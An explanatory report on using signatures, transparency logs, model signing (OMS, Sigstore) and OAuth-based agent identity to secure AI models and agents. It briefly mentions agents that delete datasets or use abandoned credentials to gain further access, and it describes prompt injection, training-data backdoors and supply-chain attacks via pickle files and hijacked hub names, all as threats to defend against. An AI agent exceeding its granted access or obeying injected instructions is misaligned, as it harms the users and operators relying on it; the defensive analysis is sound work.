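# Using code signing, identity management and other established security tools to operate AI systems safely

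## What signatures, identities and provenance records establish

Code signing, identity management and provenance tracking are security techniques for checking where a piece of software came from, whether anyone has altered it, and what a person or program may do. Windows uses code signing to check the programs people install. Companies use identity management to control which employees and services can reach which data. AI developers have begun to apply the same techniques to the large files that contain their models, to outputs such as generated images, and to agents, which are AI programs that take actions such as sending email or running code. Specialists disagree about how much protection this gives. Much of the disagreement is about what the tools establish when they work as designed, which is less than the word "verified" on an installation screen suggests.

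### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing any byte changes the hash. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding such a pair (a "collision") for SHA-256 by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make. Collisions have been found in older hash functions such as MD5, and the Flame malware of 2012 relied on a certificate forged with an MD5 collision. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as largely closed since Microsoft deprecated MD5 certificates in 2013.

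A hash is useful only to someone who already has the right one to compare it with. Many package managers, the programs that fetch and install software libraries, record each library's hash and refuse a file whose hash later differs. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that this check shows the bytes have not changed since the first download, but not whether they were right to begin with. An attacker who can replace a file on a download server can often also replace the hash published beside it.

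A digital signature ties the hash to a key. Every signature scheme has three operations:

1. Generate keys. The signer's computer produces a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have.
2. Sign. The signer's computer hashes the file and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, a short string of bits.
3. Verify. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key runs a check that returns yes or no. If a single byte of the file has changed, the answer is no.

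*Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, from the US standards institute NIST, sets out the signature schemes approved for US federal use, for both stored and transmitted data. The signer uses a private key to make a signature, and others use the matching public key to check it. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so anyone with the public key can check a signature that only the holder of the private key can make.

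A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how a stranger can check a signature without knowing the signer's secret. The signer picks two secret primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. The signer then uses the primes to compute a matching secret exponent, 7. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the signer computes 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A stranger can check it using only the public numbers, by computing 16^3 = 4,096 and confirming that the remainder on division by 33 is 4, the file's hash. The obvious way to forge a signature is to factor 33 and use the primes to compute the secret exponent. Real RSA adds padding and uses far larger numbers. A 2048-bit key has a 617-digit public number, and nobody is known to have factored one.

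Key length matters because attacks improve. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reported in November that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, had made it easier to forge signatures under old 1024-bit RSA keys and had found a more efficient way to factor those keys. Kovacs also reported that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

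### Certificates, timestamps and revocation

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation or program, a link that the arithmetic alone does not establish. The signer is usually a certificate authority, a company that checks applicants' identities. Operating systems come with a list of authorities whose certificates they accept. To release a Windows program, a developer proves its identity to an authority, receives a certificate, signs the program's hash with the private key, and ships the program, signature and certificate together. Windows then checks the signature and the certificate, and warns the user if either is missing or invalid.

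Code-signing certificates typically expire well before people stop using the software signed with them. To keep old but legitimate programs from triggering warnings, a separate timestamp authority records when the developer made the signature. Windows continues to accept the signature after the certificate expires, provided the developer signed while the certificate was still valid. Zhao and colleagues observe that signed malware can also pass this check indefinitely unless someone intervenes.

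A certificate authority can intervene by revoking a certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. The authority publishes a list of revoked certificates or answers queries about individual ones. Because signatures can be timestamped, it must also choose an effective date, and only signatures made after that date become invalid. A date that is too late leaves the attacker's signatures valid, while one that is too early causes the victim's legitimate software to fail the check. Kim, Kwon and colleagues found in *The Broken Shield* that authorities had set some dates wrongly, so that signed malware stayed valid after revocation, and that some computers kept trusting revoked certificates because they never received the revocation information.

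More recent figures are no better. Certificate authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates used to sign malware in Zhao and colleagues' dataset. They could no longer revoke some of the others, because the certificates needed to sign the revocation notices had expired.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a given private key approved the exact bytes that were signed. If a certificate is attached, it also shows that the issuing authority was satisfied, when it issued the certificate, that the key belonged to the named party. It does not show that the named party still had sole control of the key at the time of signing, or that the bytes are safe to run.

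Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the standard example of malicious software with a valid signature. Its makers built it to sabotage industrial control systems, most likely in Iran, by reprogramming the controllers that run the machinery. The worm installed itself deep in Windows using drivers, low-level programs that Windows trusts less when they are unsigned. The earliest known sample, from June 2009, had no signed drivers. A 2011 dossier by the security company Symantec dates the first signed driver to 25 January 2010. Its signature was valid, and the certificate belonged to Realtek, a real maker of computer hardware. Verisign, the certificate authority, revoked the certificate on 16 July, almost six months later. The next day the security company Eset found another Stuxnet driver, signed with a certificate belonging to a second hardware company, JMicron. Verisign revoked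 that certificate on 22 July.

How the attackers got the keys is uncertain. Symantec thought someone might have entered the two companies' premises, which were close together. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* raised the possibility that an insider or a key-stealing program took them. Every check worked as designed and correctly showed that Realtek's key had signed the file.

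Securelist explained that revocation only stopped the attackers from signing anything else, and that the driver they had already signed would still load without any warning. The same rule kept Realtek's and JMicron's legitimate drivers working. Expiry did not help either. eWeek's *Malware Stealing Digital Certificates Raises Security Concerns* noted that the Realtek certificate had already expired in June.

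Stuxnet was exceptional in its purpose, but signed malicious software is common. Zhao and colleagues gathered 3,216,113 malicious Windows files that carried signatures. Many of the signatures were crude copies that Windows would reject, but about 1.9 million files had certificates from publicly trusted authorities, which Windows presents as coming from a verified developer. Most of those files were adware and similar nuisances, and about 228,000 were malware. The researchers traced 284 certificates to stolen keys, 193 to stolen company identities and 125 to invented companies, but could not determine how abusers had obtained more than 22,000 others. The cases of stolen and invented identities show that the identity check behind a certificate can fail even when nobody has stolen a key.

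The proof also depends on the mathematics of the signature scheme, and in December 2026 some of that mathematics is in doubt. On 2 December three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). They said the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, explained that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies plan to replace the cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule.

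The affected algorithms have not been publicly identified. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, NIST has made only one statement, on 3 December, and named none of them. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, infers from the wording of the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or significantly weaker than people thought. Those curves underlie Ed25519 and P-256 signatures, two of the most common kinds. Valsorda thinks RSA and the larger curve P-384 might serve as a stopgap. Other specialists are calmer. Those whom Geller (2026) consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly.

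If Valsorda is right, this is a serious problem for signatures, because someone who can break a signature scheme can sign as Realtek, or as an AI company, without stealing a signing key. Revoking one certificate does not help when every key of that type is weak. Old signatures also lose value unless an independent record, itself protected by sound cryptography, shows that they existed before the break.

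The intended replacement is ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, which Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect. Separate results from Anthropic, published on 30 November, do concern the mathematics behind ML-DSA. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers judged that attack far from practical because it needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical. The panel recommended continuing the move and building systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), an executive order moved the deadline for US federal agencies to finish theirs from 2035 to 2030.

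### Transparency logs

Stolen keys and careless certificate authorities do the most harm when nobody notices. A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signatures that makes later alterations detectable. A company can watch the log for certificates or releases in its name that it never approved. Pressure from browser makers has put web certificates into such logs. Code signing has no equivalent on that scale, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues describe it as more closed and opaque than the web certificate system.

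A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, is a tree of hashes that makes a log checkable. If a log has four entries, A, B, C and D, its software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, A's with B's and C's with D's, and finally hashes the two pair hashes together. The last hash, called the tree head, depends on every entry, so changing any entry changes the tree head.

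Suppose a user holds entry C and the tree head, and wants proof that C is in the log. The log operator sends D's hash and the combined hash of A and B. The user hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, combines that with the hash of A and B, and compares the outcome with the tree head. If they match, the user knows that C is in the log without having seen A, B or D.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log2(n) hashes. For a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 SHA-256 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte, and a phone can check it in an instant.

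The operator also signs each tree head. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes the signed head as a commitment that makes misbehaviour undeniable. If the operator later deletes an entry, the recomputed head no longer matches the signed one, and anyone who kept the old head has the evidence. A dishonest operator could still maintain two trees and show different ones to different people. Outsiders can guard against this by comparing heads or countersigning them. Under IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, each authority would log everything it issues, other parties would countersign the log, and every certificate would carry proof that the log includes it.

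A log would not have stopped the first malicious Realtek signature. It might have shortened the six months, but only if Windows had refused signatures missing from the log and somebody at Realtek had been reading it.

### Identity, permission and origin

Authentication establishes who someone is, while authorization determines what they may do. A bank can verify that a request comes from a particular customer's AI agent without knowing whether that agent may transfer $10,000. Certificates provide authentication, but authorization requires a written rule and a way to deliver the rule's result to the point where a program makes a request.

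A program usually proves its permissions with an access token, a time-limited credential that sets out what its bearer may do at a given service, such as read a calendar until six o'clock but not change it. An identity service issues the token after the user logs in and agrees, and the program presents it with each request. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one. Securelist has described a hacking group that targeted such tokens to get into companies' Gmail accounts. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token can be used but does not prevent the theft.

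A provenance record, which software engineers often call an attestation, is a signed statement of where something came from and how it was made. Nesbitt explains how in-toto, an open-source framework, uses these records. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps for building the software, who may carry out each one, and what each may take from the step before. The person or machine performing each step signs a record of the hashes of the files that went in and came out. The recipient then checks for an unbroken chain from source code to finished file. In 2024 users discovered malicious code in xz, a widely used compression tool. A trusted maintainer had added it to the release archive but not to the public source code. If a plan had required the archive to match the source, the archive would have failed verification. The records are only as reliable as whoever signs them, so if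 the plan authorizes a build machine that has been compromised, the records that machine signs will still pass verification.

Remote attestation covers software that is already running. The processor produces a signed report of which software it has loaded. A customer who rents a server in someone else's data centre can check the report remotely by comparing its hashes with those of the software they expected. The signing key is inside the chip, so the customer relies more on the chip's manufacturer than on the data centre's owner.

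### The parts of an AI system that an attacker can change

An AI system has more parts than a conventional program, which is mostly code. These parts often come from different suppliers, and tampering with any of them can change what users get.

| Part | What it is | What tampering can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns | Plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present |
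| Weights | The numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes | Change answers on selected subjects and leave the rest alone |
| Tokenizer | The rules that split text into the numbered pieces a model processes | Make the system treat one word as another |
| Chat template | A short script that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects | Insert hidden instructions into every conversation |
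| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions to the model | Remove restrictions or redirect the model's work |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that adjust an existing model | Alter behaviour while the original model's files stay intact |
| Serving software | The programs that load the model and handle requests | Substitute another model, copy private data or edit replies |
| Agent credentials | The keys and tokens an agent uses at other services | Let a thief act as the agent, or give the agent more access |
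| Outputs | The text, code, images and audio the system produces | Change content after the fact or misstate its source |

Signing suits some of the nine parts much better than others. It suits weights well because they are fixed files that a developer releases once and thousands of people download, much like the software code signing was developed for. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that puts weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets under a single signature, since a signature on the weights alone would not reveal tampering with the chat template. Signing is less suited to system prompts, which may change every week, and agents' credentials, which may change every hour. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the AI reads, such as a web page or an email, and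 the AI follows them. This attack alters none of the nine parts, so every signature stays valid.

These differences lead to three main views of what the established tools can do for AI. The first is that the tools are largely sufficient, and what remains is to extend them to model files, agents and outputs and get people to use them. The second is that a signature on a file doesn't show what a remote machine actually ran, so the computation itself must be verified. The third is that the worst threats come from the behavior of correctly signed and identified models, which credentials don't describe.

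## The case for signing AI models like software

The first view is that a released AI model is a folder of files, and that anyone who distributes files should sign them. Its main backers are Google, NVIDIA and two industry groups they belong to: the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which maintains security tools for open-source software, and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which publishes guidance on protecting AI systems.

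Google bases its argument on how companies build AI products. One team trains a large model. A second team, often at another company, trains it further for a particular task (fine-tuning). A third builds the result into an application. The teams usually share the model through a model hub, a website that stores models for download. The largest is Hugging Face. Someone could alter the files at any handover, and the recipient could not tell by looking at them, because a model's weights are a very long list of numbers. Google wants developers to sign a model during training and every later recipient to check the signature before using the model.

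### Attacks on model downloads

In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes the attack. The attackers copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The script printed fake training output, then called a function that was named as if it checked the files' integrity but fetched commands from the internet. On Windows computers, these commands installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers inflated both numbers, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed two automatic patterns.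 A user who required OpenAI's signature would have been safe, because the attackers could not have produced it.

Attackers can also take over a real publisher's name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher and title, and many programs fetch models by that name alone. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone else could register its name. They registered abandoned names whose models Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered to customers, and uploaded models with hidden code under the old titles. When they deployed these models on both services, they gained remote access to the machines running them.

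Thousands of open-source projects also referred to names that were open to takeover. Models that had changed owners were especially risky. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so everything appears to work until an attacker registers the old name and users get the attacker's model instead. Google now scans for orphaned models every day, but Saraf and Balassiano warned that any organisation that fetches models by name alone was still exposed.

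A model can also be at risk during upload to a hosting service. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, published in June 2026, reported a flaw in Google's programming toolkit for Vertex AI that let an attacker hijack another customer's model upload and run code.

The "pickle" in that title is Python's built-in format for saving objects, which many developers use to save models. It makes many of these attacks worse because a pickle file contains instructions that the computer carries out to rebuild the object. These instructions can import and call functions, so an attacker can write a file that runs a system command of their choice as soon as someone loads the model. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only data in a fixed layout, so there are no instructions to carry out.

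Pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (2025) found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising. Some of those downloads were probably harmless, because publishers often keep an old pickle file next to a safetensors version and downloads are counted for the whole repository.

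Hugging Face scans pickle files for suspicious instructions, but scanning is unreliable. Qin and colleagues found that its scanner, PickleScan, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Another scanner, ModelScan, missed every example of one attack the team discovered. The team's own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in a test set and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones, but attackers have not yet had much time to work around it.

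A signed pickle file can still be unsafe, but the signature lets the user decide whether to trust a named publisher to run code on their machine. Most people decide about ordinary software the same way. An organisation can also require signatures and refuse pickle files altogether.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 and published the underlying format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), that June. Signing a model takes four steps:

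1. Hash every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template.
2. Write a manifest, which is a list of each file's path and hash.
3. Sign the manifest.
4. Store the manifest, the signature and whatever a stranger needs to check them (such as a certificate) in a separate file, usually named model.sig.

Simpler designs suit models badly. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files that were never meant to go together, such as new weights with an old tokenizer. If the developer instead signed the whole folder as one block, a user would have to download and check everything, even if they needed only one of the several formats that hubs often offer. With a manifest, as CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains, a user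 can check only the files they plan to load. Keeping the signature in its own file lets the method work for any model format, including future ones.

To verify a model, the tool first checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the list, as the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* describes. When Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted the model's configuration file, verification failed.

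A careful check also looks for files that are not on the list. The fake OpenAI release did its damage through an extra script, and an attacker could add a similar script to a genuine model without changing any of the signed files. CoSAI suggests that hubs reject uploads with unlisted files.

### Signing with a login instead of a stored key

The Stuxnet attackers could sign as Realtek because a long-lived private key existed for them to obtain. OMS accepts ordinary keys and certificates, but Google recommends Sigstore, a free set of open-source signing services that does away with the stored key. People call this "keyless" signing, although a key does exist for a short time. It works as follows:

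1. The developer, or the automated system that trains the model, logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. The provider issues a token that names the account.
2. The signer's computer creates a new key pair. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to the account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
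3. The computer signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and certificate and returns proof that they are in the log.
5. Later, a user checks the signature, the certificate and the log proof, and compares the account and identity provider with the ones they expected.

The log entry also serves as a timestamp, so users can verify the model years after the certificate expires. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also presents the log as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had approved it. That is a little optimistic, since it works only if someone at the company reads the log. An attacker who takes over the account or the release pipeline can also sign models.

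The comparison with the expected account in step 5 is easy to skip, and skipping it defeats the purpose. Suppose a lab releases a model with four files and signs it as release@lab.example, an account with Google. An attacker who controls a download site changes one byte of the tokenizer. With invented and shortened hashes, the user's tool would find this:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
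|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 7c1e | 7c1e | Yes |
| config.json | 09ab | 09ab | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | e52d | 41f8 | No |
| chat_template.jinja | b370 | b370 | Yes |

One mismatch is enough for the tool to reject the model. The attacker might edit the manifest to list 41f8 for the tokenizer, but then the lab's signature would no longer match the manifest and the check would still fail.

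The attacker would do better to delete the lab's signature, log in to Sigstore as mallory@mail.example, and sign a new manifest. Now all four hashes match, the signature is valid, the certificate is genuine and the log contains the entry. A tool will accept the model if it checks only for a valid signature, but will reject it if it checks that release@lab.example signed it.

For this reason, the command that Maruseac and colleagues describe for verifying Sigstore signatures takes both the expected account and the expected identity provider. The provider matters because two people can have the same username at different providers. The user also needs to learn the right account from somewhere other than the download page, since whoever wrote a fake page can put their own account on it. The attackers behind the fake OpenAI model could easily have signed it under their own account.

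### The cost of hashing large models

Making a signature takes milliseconds, but hashing a large model takes much longer because the computer has to read every byte. *Sentry* reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025). Hashing time grows in proportion to model size. A 100-gigabyte model can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025).

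The time this check takes hardly matters to someone who downloads a model once. A 100-gigabyte model takes at least 13 minutes to download at one gigabit per second, and the check adds only modestly to that. The time is a bigger problem for a company that starts new copies of a model whenever demand rises and wants to check each one. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that checking dozens of model variants a day could take hours of computing time.

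Sentry moves the hashing to the GPU, the chip that runs the model. Conventional hashing works through a file from start to finish, but Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once, and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Its fastest version ran 11 to 269 times faster than the ordinary processor. At 269 times faster, a 26-second job would take about a tenth of a second. The gains were smallest for SHA-256, at most 30 times on the team's main test GPU, because ordinary processors have special circuits for it.

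Hashing on the GPU also improves security. If a server checks a file and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker may be able to change the data in between. Sentry instead checks the weights on the GPU, where the model will use them.

The results may not hold for the largest models, because GPT2-XL was the biggest one Gan and Ghodsi tested, and some current models have hundreds of times as many parameters and run across many GPUs. Sentry also hashes weights in memory, not files on disk, so the tokenizer and chat template would still need a conventional check. Many companies could save time more simply by hashing several files at once on an ordinary processor, since developers usually split large models into many files and OMS hashes each one separately.

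### Maturity levels and AI bills of materials

A signature on a finished model shows who released it but not how they made it. CoSAI therefore treats signing as the start of a longer process and describes three levels of maturity.

At level 1, *basic artifact integrity*, the developer signs the model's files, as described above. Level 2, *signature chaining and lineage*, covers models made from other models. A company that fine-tunes the lab's model would sign its own version and include a link to the lab's signed original, so that a customer could trace the model back to the lab. At level 3, *structured attestations, model provenance, and policy integration*, developers add signed records of how they made the model and how it performed in tests. A customer's software can then apply rules, such as refusing any model trained on data the customer has not approved.

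Much of the information for the higher levels would come from an AI bill of materials. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean, a contributor to OpenSSF's signing project, describes this as an inventory of a model's components, training datasets, base models and software dependencies. The bill of materials would accompany the OMS signature and a separate provenance record of how the developer built the model. All three could use the same signed format.

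Signing models would help companies when something goes wrong. If researchers discover that someone has poisoned a popular dataset, companies will want to know at once which of their models were trained on it. Today a company might have to ask each supplier and wait for a reply. In a talk abstract, OpenSSF (2025) proposed combining signatures, bills of materials and other records in a searchable database to answer such questions.

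These records are harder to check than a manifest, which anyone can verify by hashing the files again. Nobody can reliably list a model's training datasets by inspecting its weights, so a developer could leave out an embarrassing one. CoSAI responds that the signature links a false statement to the party that made it, so customers can stop trusting that party once they find out. This should work fairly well for large companies with reputations to protect, but it will do less to deter an anonymous uploader who can open a new account.

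Most of this was still a plan in 2025. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced OMS, they described a section of the format for extra information but said support would come later.

### Who signs and who checks

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and the catalog marks them with a "Signed" badge. One of the paper's examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Customers can use NVIDIA's certificate to verify that NVIDIA published the copy, but they rely on NVIDIA to have obtained the right weights from Meta.

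Google has not gone as far with Kaggle, the model hub it owns. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but describes the work as an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, developers upload models as usual and Kaggle automatically signs each one under the uploader's identity.

Automatic signing would probably get many more models signed, but it gives up part of the protection. CoSAI says signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. That is true if the developer signs before uploading, because the hub cannot make the developer's signature. If the hub signs instead, an attacker who controls it may be able to sign altered models in any developer's name. The log would contain evidence of this, but users would already have downloaded the models. Signing at upload also does not protect against changes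 made between training and upload, which is why CoSAI advises signing as early as possible.

Hugging Face matters most because of its size, but there is little evidence that models there are routinely signed. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) reported that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face gave no indication that an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained. That same month, Red Hat listed integration with Hugging Face as a hope for the future. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, October 2026) still named only one hub, NVIDIA's catalog, in its account of model signing. It also noted that many people run quantized copies made by third parties, which a signature on the original weights does not cover.

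Even less is known about how many people verify signatures. NVIDIA leaves verification to its customers, who must install a tool, download the model and signature separately, fetch NVIDIA's certificate and run a command. It doesn't say how many do, and there seems to be no public count for any hub. NVIDIA also tells customers to fetch the certificate from the NGC service itself. An attacker who controlled NGC might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful customer would obtain the certificate once and keep it.

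CoSAI predicts in a summary of its paper that model signing will become as essential to AI as certificates are to web security. Web certificates work largely because browsers check them automatically and warn users about problems. Programs that load models would need to do the same. Google and Sigstore hope to build signing and verification into common AI frameworks such as PyTorch, so that developers don't have to change their code. Until then, signing protects only people who make the extra effort to use it.

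### Whether encrypted downloads and pinned hashes are enough

Engineers often object that they already have this protection. An encrypted connection to the hub stops anyone from altering a file in transit, and their software pins each model to a recorded hash or exact version, as package managers do. Nesbitt reports having this conversation four or five times in a month, and concedes that a signature adds almost nothing visible on an ordinary day.

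The objection is partly right. Pinning would have protected existing users from the name takeovers that Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated, and it is the first remedy they recommend. Users can already pin any model on Hugging Face without any action by the publisher. A company that pins its models and never updates them gets most of the benefit of signing.

However, encryption and pinning do not help with the first download. An encrypted connection shows that the user is talking to Hugging Face, but the file there may still be the wrong one. People who downloaded the fake OpenAI model had an encrypted connection, and anyone who pinned it would have received the same malware every time. The problem returns with each update, because the user has to replace the old hash and needs a reason to trust the new one. With signatures, a user who has learned the publisher's identity once can use it to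 check every later release.

Unlike pinning, signing does not stop a hub from passing off an old release as the latest. A release keeps its valid signature even after the publisher has found a serious flaw and replaced it, so a compromised hub could still offer it as current. Nesbitt describes how The Update Framework, an open-source system for protecting software updates, deals with this. The repository signs a numbered statement of which files are current, and users' software rejects any statement with a lower number than the last one it received. An OMS signature covers one release at a time, so a hub would have to add this protection separately.

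## The case for giving AI agents verified identities

A signature on a model covers the model file, not the agent, which is a running program. The agent passes a user's request to a model, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result to the model and repeats this until the task is finished. It needs access to accounts, payment systems and private data. Supporters of verified identities argue that companies already have good standards for identifying programs and limiting their access, and should apply them to agents.

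Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) make this argument most fully in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The six authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They describe an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which combines existing standards and adds no new protocol. The latest version of their draft is dated 6 July 2026. By 9 September, the WIMSE working group, which develops internet standards for identifying programs across different companies' systems, had adopted the draft as the starting point for its own. The group will work on the text, which is still some way from being a standard.

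One worry is that developers are inventing separate identity systems for AI, which may not work together and may repeat old mistakes. *WIMSE Interim* (Stride and Richer, 2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records Kasselman's summary: "AI is software - we are not starting from scratch."

The unpredictability of agents is arguably the best reason to take this view. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warned that an agent with broad access may try unexpected tools, delete whole datasets, or use abandoned credentials to get further access. If nobody can predict what an agent will try, it makes sense to block any access it does not need. That protection works even when the model behaves badly, although an agent can still misuse the access it has.

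### Shared passwords and static API keys

Many people give an agent their own password, which NIST describes as a common pattern for both personal and work accounts. The service then treats the agent's login as the user's and cannot distinguish their actions, which is a serious problem if someone later disputes a payment. Running an agent under the laptop owner's account has much the same effect.

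Developers often use an API key instead, a long string that a service issues to a customer and accepts from any program that sends it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" for several reasons. Anyone who copies the key can use it, because the service does not require proof that the sender holds a matching private key. The key does not identify which agent is calling. It usually stays valid for a long time, and replacing it is laborious because someone has to update every program that uses it.

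API keys also tend to give access to everything a service offers. NIST notes that people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that agents carry them across many networks and tools, which makes leaks more likely.

### How an agent would book a trip

Suppose Ana asks an agent run by Wayfare, an invented travel company, to book a return flight from Boston to Lisbon for under $900.

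Before the agent does anything, Wayfare's platform checks what program it is. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming running programs and giving them credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE gathers facts about the program, such as which machine it is on and how the platform started it, and compares them with rules an administrator has written. If the facts match the rules, SPIRE issues a name, such as spiffe://wayfare.example/booking-agent, and a certificate that links the name to a new key pair. This short-lived credential is called a workload identity. The platform renews it automatically, so nobody has to store a password for the agent.

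Each company can decide how much evidence to require before giving an agent an identity. Kasselman and colleagues list remote attestation and provenance records among the options, so Wayfare could refuse an identity to any agent whose model files lack a valid signature. They say that the agent's ordinary code may use its credentials, but the language model must never have access to them, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model reveal them.

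Ana then authorizes the agent through OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether one app may use another:

1. The agent sends Ana's browser to the airline's authorization server, which issues access tokens.
2. Ana logs in there, preferably with a passkey, and sees what the agent wants to do. If she agrees, the server sends the agent a one-time code through her browser.
3. The agent sends the code back to the server directly and proves its own identity with its workload credential.
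4. The server issues an access token to the agent.

The agent never sees Ana's password. Someone who intercepts the code cannot exchange it for a token without also having the agent's private key.

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, short pieces of signed text with named fields. With invented values, Ana's token might contain:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | login.airline.example | The server that issued the token |
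| sub | ana-4821 | The user who gave permission |
| client_id | spiffe://wayfare.example/booking-agent | The agent acting for her |
| aud | api.airline.example | The service that should accept the token |
| scope | flights.search flights.book | What the agent may do |
| iat | 14:00 | When the server issued the token |
| exp | 14:10 | When the token expires |
| jti | 5c1e | A unique number for tracing the token |

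The airline can tell from the token that Wayfare's agent is acting for Ana, which it couldn't do if the agent logged in with her password. The airline can then treat the two differently, for example by letting only Ana close her account. The token's audience field, aud, names the airline, so a hotel should reject the token even if the agent sends it there by mistake.

The $900 figure doesn't appear in the table. Scopes are usually fixed phrases, so permission to book flights covers a $9,000 seat as well as a $300 one. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth that allows more detailed permissions. Wayfare could use it to ask for a price limit, but the airline would have to support the extension and enforce the limit.

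The token also needs protection against theft. The agent can sign each request with its private key, or attach a short signed proof made for that request. The airline then rejects anyone who presents the token without the key. A thief who breaks into the agent's machine might be able to use both the token and the key, so Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping keys in protected hardware where possible.

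Wayfare's agent might hand the flight search to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the job. The sub-agent does not need permission to book anything. It can use OAuth Token Exchange to trade the original token for one that still names Ana but identifies the sub-agent as the one acting, permits only searches, and expires after two minutes. The authorization server has to apply a rule that narrows the permissions, because the exchange does not do this automatically. Long chains of agents create further difficulties.

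If Ana also wants a hotel, the agent needs a token from the hotel's authorization server. It can exchange its existing token for a signed grant and present the grant to the hotel, if the hotel trusts the server that signed it. This works best inside a company, where one login service covers many applications. A hotel with no connection to the airline would probably ask Ana for consent again.

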